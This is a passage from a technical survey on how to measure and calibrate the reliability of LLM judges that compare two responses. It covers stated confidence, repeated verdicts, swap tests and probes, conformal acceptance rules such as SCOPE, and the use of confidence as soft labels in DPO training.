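Radharapu and colleagues compared signals on JudgeBench for seven judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. The signals included semantic entropy, which groups sampled outputs by meaning and measures how widely they spread, much as verdict entropy does for letters. They also included a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts whether a verdict is right from the model's internal activations. The table gives each signal's AUROC, with the judges ordered by accuracy.

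| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | Token probability | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 54.9% | 0.468 | 0.547 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 54.9% | 0.535 | 0.542 | 0.507 | 0.554 |
| Llama 70B | 64.4% | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.515 | 0.581 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 66.9% | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.596 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned | 77.6% | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.643 | 0.691 |
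| GPT-OSS 20B | 79.7% | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.435 | 0.620 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.7% | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.515 | 0.712 |

Stated confidence ranked verdicts at least as well as the token probability for every judge, the reverse of what Badshah and colleagues found. This is probably because the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and a verdict's token probability carries little information once the preceding text has determined the verdict. Stated confidence also ranked verdicts better for more accurate judges. A judge that can't solve the problems in JudgeBench has little basis for knowing which ones it got wrong.

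Semantic entropy was clearly better than stated confidence only for the weakest judge. For the other six, the difference was under 0.04 in either direction, so drawing several samples gave almost no improvement over asking the judge for a single confidence number.

Which of the two text-only signals was better calibrated depended on the model family. On human preferences, the share of ten runs that gave the majority verdict had an expected calibration error of about 0.07 for both Qwen judges, compared with 0.19 for stated confidence. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the majority share had the higher error, at 0.22 compared with 0.12 for stated confidence.

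A developer who sees only text cannot use the probe, but its results show how much access to the model's internals would add. On average, its AUROC was about 0.01 higher than that of stated confidence, but it was better calibrated. On the two datasets that supplied its training data, its ECE for the six Llama and Qwen judges was 0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.07 to 0.21 for stated confidence. For GPT-OSS 20B the gap was smaller, at 0.12 against 0.15 on checkable answers and 0.17 against 0.22 on human preferences. The calibration comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts, while the stated numbers were uncorrected, and a developer with the same labels could correct those too.

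### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree most on Chatbot Arena, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.48 in Badshah and colleagues' study and 0.65 in the other. The judges' size and age don't explain the gap. Badshah and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge did no better than their 7-billion-parameter one, and the judges that did better in the other study were small and no newer than theirs.

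The prompt is a more likely cause. Badshah and colleagues added one line to a prompt about evaluating two responses: "Provide a score between 0.0 (total guess) and 1.0 (absolute certainty)." The prompt didn't define the score as the chance that the verdict was right. Radharapu and colleagues had their judges mention any doubts while reasoning, then give a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the judgement was to be correct.

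Missing confidence values may also have made some results worse. For Skywork-Critic, the ECE of stated confidence equals the accuracy minus 0.5 on all three benchmarks, to within 0.001. A constant confidence of 50% would produce this result. The software may have filled in 0.5 when the critic's output contained no number, although the paper doesn't say so.

*VERA* (2026) provides a third measurement on MT-Bench, using 6,710 human judgements and judge models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.533 and 0.566, slightly but reliably above chance. The study also varied the harness, the software that organises the judge's calls. For the smaller judge, a panel with retrieved examples, which made more calls to the same model, raised the AUROC from 0.533 to 0.565, still a weak signal, and lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 59.6%.

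Removing human ties also changes the figures, because it removes many of the closest pairs. Suppose a developer adds 25 human ties to the 100 pairs in the worked example and counts either choice as an error. If a swap changes the verdict on 15 of them, the AUROC of swap agreement rises from 0.66 to 0.70. Each study treats ties the same way for every signal, so this is mainly a problem when comparing studies.

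The choice of reference labels matters even more. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.75 against the majority preference. If one annotator departs from the majority at random on 20% of pairs, the AUROC against that annotator's labels is 0.61. Real disagreement is concentrated on close pairs, where confidence should already be low, so the actual drop may be smaller. Annotator disagreement may partly explain why averaged token probabilities did better on RewardBench than on Chatbot Arena for all four judges, since each Arena vote comes from one user and many RewardBench pairs contain a definite error.

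### Evidence on newer judges

No published study appears to compare stated confidence, repeats and swaps on the same preference pairs using the frontier judges of 2026. The nearest evidence suggests that the older ranking of signals may not hold. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) tested up to 18 models on three evaluation datasets and found that stated confidence had become a better signal than token probabilities on leading proprietary models released after 2025. Prompts that warned the model about overconfidence and had it debate itself improved calibration further, with little loss of accuracy on the newer models. This result doesn't establish whether stated confidence now beats a swap test.

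A confidence score can also be computed from a judge's written reasoning, even if the judge doesn't state a number. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) studied judges that verify an answer through a series of smaller checks. It scored how well those checks matched the final verdict, how clearly the claims passed or failed, and how well the evidence supported them, then combined the three scores using labelled examples. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini, from a single call. For three Qwen3.5 judges, the AUROC was 0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.32 to 0.49 for their token probabilities. A judge that compares two responses against a checklist could use the same method, but the published results are for verification.

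In question answering, even the choice of measure can change which signal does better. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement among repeated answers had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence. But accepting answers in order of stated confidence gave a lower error rate, averaging 0.30 over all levels of coverage, compared with 0.44 for agreement. Neither difference is reliable with so few questions.

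Wang and Zhang compared 24 text-only methods on four models, including GPT-5 mini, and none was best in every setting. Methods that combined several signals did well in most settings. One of them adds 0.7 times the consistency of sampled answers to 0.3 times the model's own check of its answer. A developer could combine swap agreement with stated confidence in the same way, with weights chosen on labelled pairs.

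A developer with a newer judge can run the missing comparison on their own data. If the judge is right on 80% of 500 labelled pairs, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.03. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish a signal with an AUROC of 0.70 from guessing, but not to reliably distinguish 0.70 from 0.75.

The table below combines the AUROC ranges from Badshah and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, Radharapu and colleagues and *VERA*. The row on written reasoning comes from Qi and colleagues instead. Because the judges and pairs differ, a signal with a higher range isn't necessarily better.

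| Signal | Calls per pair | What it responds to | What it misses | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1, or 2 if asked separately | Doubts the judge can put into words | Errors the judge doesn't recognise | 0.43–0.69 |
| Elicited probability | 1 | The judge's estimate that A is better | The same unrecognised errors | Not reported |
| Checks in the written reasoning | 1 | Conflicts between the reasoning and the verdict | Coherent reasoning from a false premise | 0.56–0.91, on verification tasks only |
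| Repeated verdicts, same prompt | 5 or more | Random variation | Position bias and other stable errors | At most 0.50 in one study, 0.54–0.67 in another |
| Votes of simulated annotators | 5 | Sensitivity to the example judgements | Errors common to all the prompts | 0.59–0.69 |
| Swap agreement | 2 | Position bias and weak preferences | Errors made in both orders | 0.58–0.78 |
| Order-balanced sampling | 2 × repeats per order | Position bias and random variation | Errors made in both orders | Not reported |
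| Token probability, one order | 1, with logprobs | Strength of preference at the verdict token | Position bias, and doubts settled during reasoning | 0.44–0.82 |
| Token probability, both orders | 2, with logprobs | Strength of preference and position bias | Confident errors made in both orders | 0.58–0.82 |
| Trained estimator | Up to 155, with logprobs | Patterns across many prompts | Errors unlike those in its training data | 0.64–0.79 |
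| Linear probe | 1, with model internals | Internal signs of a wrong verdict | Errors unlike those in its training data | 0.52–0.71 |

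## Turning a signal into an error rate

If nine of ten repeated verdicts on a pair favour response A, the chance that A is the right label could be 95% or 55%, depending on how often the judge repeats its mistakes. To estimate that chance, a developer needs labelled pairs, for which the better response is already known from human judgement or a verifiable answer.

Extra calls can't replace the labels, because they make a repeated mistake look more certain. Mouzouni (2026) makes the same point about question answering in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, where a person checks 50 to 100 of the majority answers. Dividing the number of right answers by the number checked plus one gives a single reliability level for the system. If 83 of 100 majority verdicts are right, the level is 83/101, or 82%. Like Judge X's constant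 80% in the first section, this level estimates how many verdicts are wrong but not which ones.

Sometimes only a total matters, such as how often system A beats system B. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such totals with two accuracy figures. They judge single responses as correct or incorrect, but the formula also works for wins. Let p be the share of wins the judge gives A, q_A the share of A's true wins that it recognises, and q_B the same for B:

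true share for A = (p + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

If the judge correctly labels 90% of A's wins and 70% of B's, and picks A in 60% of comparisons, A's corrected win rate is 50%. With 100 labelled wins for each system, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 640 labels in total.

### Accuracy by score

To estimate the chance that an individual verdict is right, a developer has to relate accuracy to the score. The simplest way is binning. Suppose the developer has 300 labelled pairs, collects ten verdicts on each (five in each order), and breaks ties at random.

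| Votes for the majority | Pairs | Majority right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 180 | 153 | 85% | 79–89% |
| 9 of 10 | 40 | 29 | 73% | 57–84% |
| 7 or 8 of 10 | 50 | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| 5 or 6 of 10 | 30 | 16 | 53% | 36–70% |

Here, a judgement with nine votes out of ten has a 73% chance of being right, and the interval is wide because only 40 pairs had nine votes. A bin with an accuracy near 80% needs about 60 labels for a margin of 10 points and about 250 for a margin of 5. Since only 13% of these pairs had nine votes, getting 250 pairs with nine votes would require labelling almost 1,900 pairs.

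### Logistic and isotonic fits

Fitting a curve uses all the labels at once. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, suggests a logistic curve with a single slope, β:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz))

The signal z is positive when the judge favours A and negative when it favours B, so swapping the labels turns 74% into 26%. For repeated verdicts, z can be the log-odds of the votes, with half a vote added to each side. A nine-to-one vote gives ln(9.5 / 1.5), or 1.85. A slope of 1 would turn this into 86%, close to the 90% vote share. The slope that best fits the 300 pairs is about 0.57, which gives 74% for nine to one and 85% for ten to none.

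The range for nine votes is now 70% to 78%, much narrower than the bin's. Even 100 labelled pairs would give a range of 66% to 81%. The improvement depends on the curve having the right shape. Most of the information about the slope comes from the unanimous pairs, so if accuracy falls faster than the curve between ten votes and nine, the estimate for nine will be too high, and the range won't reflect that error.

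An isotonic fit assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled pairs by score and merges neighbouring groups whose accuracies are in the wrong order. In Landesberg's test of elicited probabilities, A won 53% of the time in one bin and 46% in the next. If both bins held the same number of pairs, the fit would assign 49.5% to each.

Sood calls isotonic fits data-efficient for a single signal but doesn't say how many labels they need. Each step in the fit is the average of the labels in it, so each step needs about as many labels as a bin does, or 60 for a margin of 10 points. With fewer, the ends of the curve are unreliable. For example, if the judgements on the five highest-scoring pairs all happen to be right, the fit gives every later judgement with a score that high a 100% chance of being right.

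### A model with three signals

A logistic model can also combine self-reported confidence, repeat frequency and swap agreement:

log-odds that the verdict is right = b₀ + b₁s + b₂v + b₃g

Here, s is the log-odds of the stated confidence and v is the log-odds of the majority's vote share. The last signal, g, is 1 if the majority is the same in both orders and 0 otherwise. Software chooses the four coefficients that best predict which labelled verdicts are right. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the developer should cap it, for example at 99%.

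Suppose the coefficients are −0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the judge states 95% confidence in each of two verdicts. The first verdict gets ten votes out of ten, so the majority is the same in both orders, and the model's estimated chance that it is right is 90%. The second gets five votes out of five in one order but only one out of five in the other, so the majority differs between orders, and the estimated chance is 63%.

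A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per signal. If 20% of verdicts are wrong, three signals need at least 30 wrong verdicts, or about 150 labelled pairs. Overlapping signals need more. For example, g is always 1 when all ten votes across both orders agree, so the data may not show how much weight to give v and how much to give g. The developer should check the model on pairs that were not used to fit it, and keep the extra signals only if they improve its predictions on those pairs.

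### Separate checks for each task

A conversion from scores to accuracy can be right on average but wrong for every task. Suppose verdicts with nine votes are right 90% of the time on arithmetic and 56% of the time on poems. An equal mixture gives 73%, which is 17 points too low for arithmetic and 17 points too high for poems. If poems later make up 80% of the pairs, the true average falls to about 63%, and the conversion is wrong on average too.

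Such differences between tasks are common. In Mouzouni's tests, GPT-4.1-nano had a reliability level of 89.8% on grade-school mathematics but only 66.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied one confidence threshold to several groups of questions. When the mix of groups changed moderately, error rates exceeded the limits for individual groups in 47% of trials.

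Sood suggests adding the topic or the response length to the fitted model. This can adjust for known differences, but the developer still needs labels from each task to check whether the adjustment works. About 60 labels per task would reveal a large error, such as the 17-point error in the example.

### SCOPE's acceptance rule

A developer building a dataset may only need to keep its error rate below a target. An accept-or-abstain rule does this by accepting verdicts whose confidence reaches a threshold and setting the rest aside. SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, uses a rule from Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, to choose the threshold:

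1. Choose a target error rate, a.
2. Score a set of labelled pairs, called the calibration set, and sort them from most to least confident.
3. At each possible threshold, count the accepted pairs, n, and the wrong verdicts among them, w.
4. Mark the threshold as qualifying if w − a·n is at most −1.
5. Use the loosest qualifying threshold for new pairs, or accept nothing if there isn't one.

With a target error rate of 0.10, each correct verdict on an accepted pair lowers the total by 0.10 and each wrong one raises it by 0.90. The accepted pairs qualify only if the total is −1 or lower, which leaves room for one new pair, since it can add at most 0.90. So 100 accepted pairs can include up to nine errors, and 50 can include up to four. Fewer than ten pairs can't qualify even with no errors.

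In the example with 300 pairs, no threshold meets a 10% target. The 180 unanimous pairs include 27 errors, so their total is 27 − 18 = 9, and looser thresholds give higher totals. With a 20% target, the unanimous pairs have a total of 27 − 36 = −9 and qualify. Adding the pairs with nine votes gives 38 − 44 = −6, which also qualifies, but then adding those with seven or eight gives 56 − 54 = 2, which is too high. The rule therefore accepts pairs with at least nine votes, which make up 73% of all pairs.

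### The theorem and the gap in its proof

The theorem behind the rule assumes that the calibration pairs and the new pairs are exchangeable, as they are when the developer draws both at random from the same pool. Under this assumption, the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most a, averaged over many draws of the calibration set and the new pair. A particular calibration set can still produce a threshold with a higher error rate. An average of 10% can also combine 2% on arithmetic with 30% on poems, so the theorem doesn't establish that any individual verdict is reliable. It also doesn't apply after the task changes, because the new pairs then come from a different pool.

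The proof has a gap, so even the average is not fully guaranteed. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that w − a·n can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, so they search the whole list for the loosest qualifying threshold. Their proof then treats the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs at that threshold. But the rule sets the threshold using the calibration labels and not the new pair's label, so the pairs are no longer interchangeable.

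The standard proof avoids this problem by comparing the chosen threshold with the one that all the pairs would give. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that monotonicity makes this comparison work, because adding one pair can move the threshold only in a safe direction. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) had already proved that a method of this kind can exceed its target by an arbitrary amount without monotonicity.

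A simple case shows that the theorem itself can fail. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of pairs at every level of confidence, and the target is 10%. In 28% of calibration sets, the ten most confident verdicts are all correct, so at least one threshold qualifies. The judge is still wrong on 12% of the new verdicts accepted, wherever the threshold falls. Calibration sets with no qualifying threshold don't lower the average error rate, because it includes only accepted verdicts. If the judge guesses at random, a threshold qualifies in only about one calibration set in 1,000, but half the accepted verdicts are wrong.

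*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as *LEC*, also reports an exact counterexample to the rule and offers a repair. The developer starts from a threshold that separate labelled data have shown to be safe, then loosens it to accept a limited number of additional calibration pairs. Suppose the safe threshold accepts half of all pairs with 6% errors, the target is 10% and there are 1,000 calibration pairs. One version of the repair then lets the threshold accept at most 20 more calibration pairs, so the stronger guarantee adds little coverage.

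The possible excess also grows with the number of thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that it is on the order of √(log m / n) for m possible thresholds and n calibration pairs. A score with few distinct values has fewer possible thresholds, so it is less likely that one will qualify by luck.

### Coverage at a 10% target

In the experiments by Badshah and colleagues, the rule kept the average error just below its target. They split 2,000 labelled pairs in half 1,000 times, choosing the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, but coverage varied much more.

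| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

Individual splits often missed the target. For Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, the average error was 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so nearly half the splits probably exceeded 10%. On JudgeBench, the two smaller Qwen judges had coverage of only 2.3% and 11.4%. Their average errors of 5.2% and 5.9% make them look more reliable than they are, because the averages appear to count a split with no accepted verdicts as having no errors.

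Some loss of coverage is unavoidable. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) shows that for a judge with overall error rate e and a target error rate a, any such rule must set aside at least (e − a) / (1 − a) of the verdicts. Llama was wrong on 23.3% of the MT-Bench pairs, so even a perfect confidence score would have required setting aside 15% of them. The actual share was 46%, mostly because the score ranked verdicts imperfectly.

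About 200 labels gave most of the coverage available with 1,000: for Llama on MT-Bench, 49.9% compared with 54.8%. Wrong labels reduced coverage much more than having fewer labels did. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% of the calibration labels at random, Llama's coverage on MT-Bench fell to 14.7%, and with 10% reversed it fell to 2.2%. The error rate stayed below the target because the wrong labels looked like mistakes by the judge. A developer with one noisy human label per pair may therefore have to discard most of the judge's good verdicts.

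Changing the task could push error rates above the target. Thresholds chosen on RewardBench produced error rates of 14.9% to 20.3% on Chatbot Arena, where the pairs are harder. Thresholds chosen on Chatbot Arena produced error rates of 3.8% to 6.7% on RewardBench, but accepted fewer verdicts than the target allowed.

### Sequential tests and stronger judges

Jung and colleagues' earlier rule starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step, it computes an upper confidence limit for the true error rate, and it stops at the first threshold whose limit exceeds the target. At 90% confidence, this limit is the highest error rate that would produce as few errors as were observed at least 10% of the time. The rule requires stronger evidence than SCOPE does, so it allows fewer errors at a 10% target.

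| Accepted pairs | SCOPE | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Cannot qualify |
| 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 200 | 19 | 14 |

In return, the developer has at least a 90% chance of drawing a calibration set for which the rule either chooses a threshold whose true error rate is within the target or accepts nothing. Testing the thresholds in order also avoids the problem in SCOPE's proof, provided that the developer fixes the list in advance. The rule can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. If the error rate rises and later falls again along the list, the rule loses coverage, but the guarantee still holds.

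Jung and colleagues also pass uncertain pairs to stronger judges. Mistral 7B judges every pair first, GPT-3.5-turbo judges those that Mistral sets aside, and GPT-4-turbo judges those that remain. Each judge gets its own threshold, chosen on the calibration pairs that the previous judges set aside. They keep the total chance of failure at 10% by giving each of the three tests a third of that 10%. The confidence scores came from Simulated Annotators, and the calibration sets had about 400 to 500 pairs.

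| Dataset | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Accepted verdicts from GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

Without abstention, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 63% of the Auto-J pairs, which can include ties. On TL;DR, Jung and colleagues also tried choosing GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed error rate, without a confidence limit. Coverage was similar, at 57.7%, but only 47.5% of runs met the target. Actual agreement on Chatbot Arena averaged 85.8%, which is surprisingly close to the target for such a high success rate, because a 90% confidence limit with 500 labels would normally leave a margin of 2 points or more.

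The thresholds still worked after one realistic change, in which the calibration pairs and the test pairs came from different chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, 91.0% of runs still met the 85% target, with coverage of 55.4%. The prompts came from the same site, though, so this was a smaller change than moving from RewardBench to Chatbot Arena.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second evaluation mode instead of a larger model. This gave higher coverage than abstention alone. The paper leaves judges without token probabilities to future work.

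### Few thresholds without token probabilities

Both rules work with any score, including one computed from text alone. But text signals have few distinct values. Swap agreement has only two, so a developer can accept every verdict, only those unchanged by a swap, or none. By the earlier estimate from Norman and colleagues' data, about 15% of GPT-5.4's JudgeBench verdicts unchanged by a swap were wrong, so no threshold that accepts any verdicts could be expected to meet a 10% error target.

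Badshah and colleagues measured the effect of coarse scores on MT-Bench by applying the sequential test to the votes of five simulated annotators, which give only three possible scores. At a 10% target, the test covered 17% to 23% of pairs, because in effect only pairs with unanimous votes could pass. SCOPE covered 25% to 54% using token probabilities averaged over both orders. The two methods differ in both the score and the rule, so the coarse score may not explain the whole gap.

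More samples create more possible thresholds. Two calls per pair give two possible majority sizes, ten give six and twenty give eleven. But the extra sizes mainly separate pairs on which the judge's verdicts already vary. In the example with 300 pairs, all ten votes agree for 60% of the pairs, and more calls would divide that group only if some of them produced a different verdict.

A second signal can divide the unanimous pairs with less computation. Suppose the judge states at least 95% confidence on 90 of the 180 unanimous pairs, and seven of those verdicts are wrong. At a 10% target, the total is 7 − 9 = −2, so SCOPE's rule now accepts these pairs and coverage rises from zero to 30%. The sequential test would still reject them because it allows at most four errors among 90 accepted pairs.

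The developer has to choose the second signal before looking at the calibration labels, or choose it with a separate set of labels. Trying several combinations on the same 300 pairs and keeping whichever passes would make a lucky result more likely. The logistic model with three signals also has to be fitted on separate labels. With 500 labels, for example, a developer could fit the model on 300 and use the other 200 to choose the threshold.

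## Using confidence to weight training labels and assign human review

An acceptance threshold treats a verdict that barely passes the same as one that is almost certain. A developer can avoid this by using the estimated probability itself as the training label. The estimate can also help decide which pairs people should check.

### Soft labels and their loss

A soft label gives a pair a probability instead of a fixed winner. Suppose the evidence from a judge puts the chance that poem A is better than poem B at 70%. The label is then q = 0.7, whereas a fixed winner would be 1 for A or 0 for B. The model in training has its own probability p that A is better, which in the Bradley-Terry model is the logistic function of the quality gap it has learned. The cross-entropy loss compares the two:

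loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Each training step pushes the gap towards A in proportion to q − p, where q is the label and p is the model's current probability that A is better. If the model has no preference yet, p is 0.5, so a fixed winner (q = 1) gives a push of 0.5, a label of 0.7 gives 0.2, a label of 0.55 gives 0.05 and a label of 0.5 gives none. With a label of 0.7, the push ends when the gap reaches 0.85, while a fixed winner keeps pushing however large the gap becomes.

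A developer can instead keep the fixed winner and multiply its loss by a weight. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses a weight of 2 × (confidence − 0.5), which is 0.4 for a confidence of 70%. The table compares the pushes towards A, and negative values are pushes towards B.

| Model's current p | Fixed winner A | Soft label 0.7 | Soft label 0.55 | Fixed winner A, weight 0.4 |
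|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.04 |

The soft label and the weight have the same effect at first, but the weighted loss keeps raising the model's confidence towards certainty, while the soft label lowers it if the model becomes overconfident.

Both methods work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO computes the gap from how much more likely each response has become since training began:

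gap = β × [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))]

Here π is the probability the model now gives a response, π₀ is the probability it gave at the start, and β is a constant. Every gap starts at zero, so the first row of the table applies to every pair's first update.

The label should be a calibrated probability, not a raw vote share. In the earlier example with 300 labelled pairs, nine votes out of ten meant a 73% chance of being right. A label of 0.9 would train the model towards a gap of 2.2, more than twice the gap of 1.0 for a label of 0.73. Even a calibrated label of 0.7 may mean either that 30% of readers prefer B, or that everyone prefers A and the judge has a 30% chance of getting it wrong. In the second case, the corresponding gap of 0.85 understates the real difference.

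*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes two methods for handling noisy labels that don't use the judge's confidence. cDPO trains the model towards a fixed level of confidence in the observed labels, and rDPO corrects for an assumed rate of reversed labels. Both use a single setting for all pairs, so they can't separate obvious pairs from doubtful ones. The clamped labels in Constitutional AI had the same weakness. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a separate confidence for each label during training. In one example, the prompt required a single number, but the response labelled as preferred gave the right number followed by a long run of irrelevant problems. *RE-PO* gave that label a confidence of about 0.04.

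### DPO-PRO

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, list three ways to get a soft label from a judge: average repeated verdicts, ask for a numerical preference score, or read the token probabilities. The first two need only text. Their method, DPO-PRO, assumes that the resulting probability may itself be wrong. At each step it replaces q with the least favourable value within a distance of

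√(ρ × q × (1 − q))

where ρ sets how much error to allow for. With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the distance is 0.145. If the model already favours A, the label drops to 0.555, and if the model favours B, it rises to 0.845. The model therefore settles at a gap of 0.22 instead of 0.85. For any label between about 0.35 and 0.65, the adjustment always pushes the gap back to zero, so DPO-PRO trains the model to have no preference on those pairs.

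Kim and colleagues first tested this on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs, with a small Phi-3 model. They treated a reward model's probabilities as the truth and mixed in reversed preferences. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. DrDPO is an earlier robust method, and the DPO-PRO column covers three values of ρ.

| Share of preferences reversed | DPO win rate | DrDPO win rate | DPO-PRO win rate |
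|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 44.9% | 40.3–43.2% |
| 30% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 33.3–35.2% |
| 60% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 28.0–29.0% |

DPO-PRO did worse than both alternatives until the researchers reversed 60% of the preferences. At that level, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.42, so the labels favour the wrong response on average. Every label also lies between 0.4 and 0.6, inside the range that DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 pushes back to no preference. Its small advantage at this level probably comes from learning less from misleading labels, which isn't much help to a developer whose judge is usually right.

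The second test is closer to the situation of a developer without token probabilities. Kim and colleagues trained the model to write rules for a maternal health programme that can make 210 service calls a week to 2,100 mothers. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair of candidate rules ten times to estimate its uncertainty. Measured against human-designed rules, DPO-PRO scored between 5,531 and 5,797 points, compared with 5,465 for DPO and 5,480 for DrDPO. DPO-PRO's win rates ranged from 13.5% to 17.7%, on either side of DPO's 15.4%.

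These gains are hard to interpret because plain DPO also improved, to 5,707, when the researchers added noise to its labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the model from fitting spurious patterns. Each test also has only one version of plain DPO, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from soft labels and how much from the adjustment.

### Dropping pairs that fail the swap test

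Many developers drop doubtful pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) removes predicted ties because preference optimisation "requires a strict preference direction". The cross-entropy loss does not require one, since it accepts a label of 0.5.

Dropping pairs whose verdict changes when the two responses are swapped removes noise. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' first verdicts with the correct answers on JudgeBench. The verdicts were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs that failed the swap test, no better than guessing, and on 60% to 69% of the pairs that passed. If 300 of 1,000 pairs fail and 65% of the remaining verdicts are right, dropping the failures raises accuracy from about 60% to 65% but leaves 245 wrong labels among the 700 kept.

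Filtering removes more close pairs than distant ones, because judges fail the test most often on close pairs, as Brocai and Becker found with school reading passages. If a developer filtered the passage pairs with GPT-5.4-mini, the closest quarter would make up 21% of the remaining data and the most distant quarter 30%. With Gemma 3 4B, which failed far more often, the shares would be 10% and 52%. A model trained on such data gets few examples of the fine distinctions that matter when all the candidate responses are good.

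The filter can also exaggerate the differences that remain. In the simple model of the swap test, keeping only sampled verdicts that agree doubles the log-odds of the judge's preference, so a model trained only on those verdicts would learn a gap twice as large as the judge's.

Applying the filter to test pairs would make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg expanded a test with comparisons involving deliberately bad responses, the judge's agreement with the reference on untied pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, although the judge was no better at comparing similar responses.

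The alternative is to keep the failed pairs with a label of 0.5, which is reasonable if the responses are about equally good. But in each JudgeBench pair, one response is correct and the other is wrong, so a failed swap there means the judge couldn't reliably identify the correct one. A label of 0.5 would then weaken any correct preference the model had learned from other pairs, so dropping the pair is safer.

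*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Dongwu Qian, 2026) shows that filtering out inconsistent verdicts can leave a preference for shorter essays in the training labels. A judge compared 382 pairs of short Chinese essays in both orders, and Qian kept the 307 pairs on which the verdicts agreed. The judge preferred the shorter essay in 68% of these. After DPO on 240 of the retained pairs, the median length of essays written by a 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 237 characters to 75, although the prompt asked for about 300.

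Restricting the data to pairs of essays that differed in length by at most 30 characters didn't solve the problem. Adding a second term to the loss, which rewarded the model for making the preferred essay more likely, brought the median length back to 156 characters according to the paper's table, or 213 according to its text. Confidence weights wouldn't have helped if the judge consistently preferred shorter essays, because those labels would have received high weights. Qian didn't train a model on all 382 pairs, so the experiment can't show whether the filter helped or hurt.

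Afzali and colleagues measured the effect of keeping only confident labels. They trained a small model on human preferences, used it to label more pairs, and trained a larger model on the pairs the small model had labelled most confidently. Smaller, more confident subsets generally gave better results, and on conversations about helpfulness the top 30% did best by a clear margin. The gain from cleaner labels can therefore outweigh the loss of close pairs.

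That evidence has limits for a developer choosing between filtering and soft labels. The confidence came from the small model's internal scores, not from swaps. Success was measured by how often a reward model scored the trained model's response above one from the same model before preference training. This measure could miss a loss of skill on fine distinctions. Each result also comes from a single run.

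### Correcting a total with human labels

People can't check every pair, but they can check a sample. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, use self-reported confidence to choose the sample and then correct the estimate for that choice. They labelled single texts, but the method also applies to preference judgements. For a developer who wants the share of comparisons that system A wins, it works as follows:

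1. The judge gives a verdict on every pair and, in a second call, the probability that the verdict is right.
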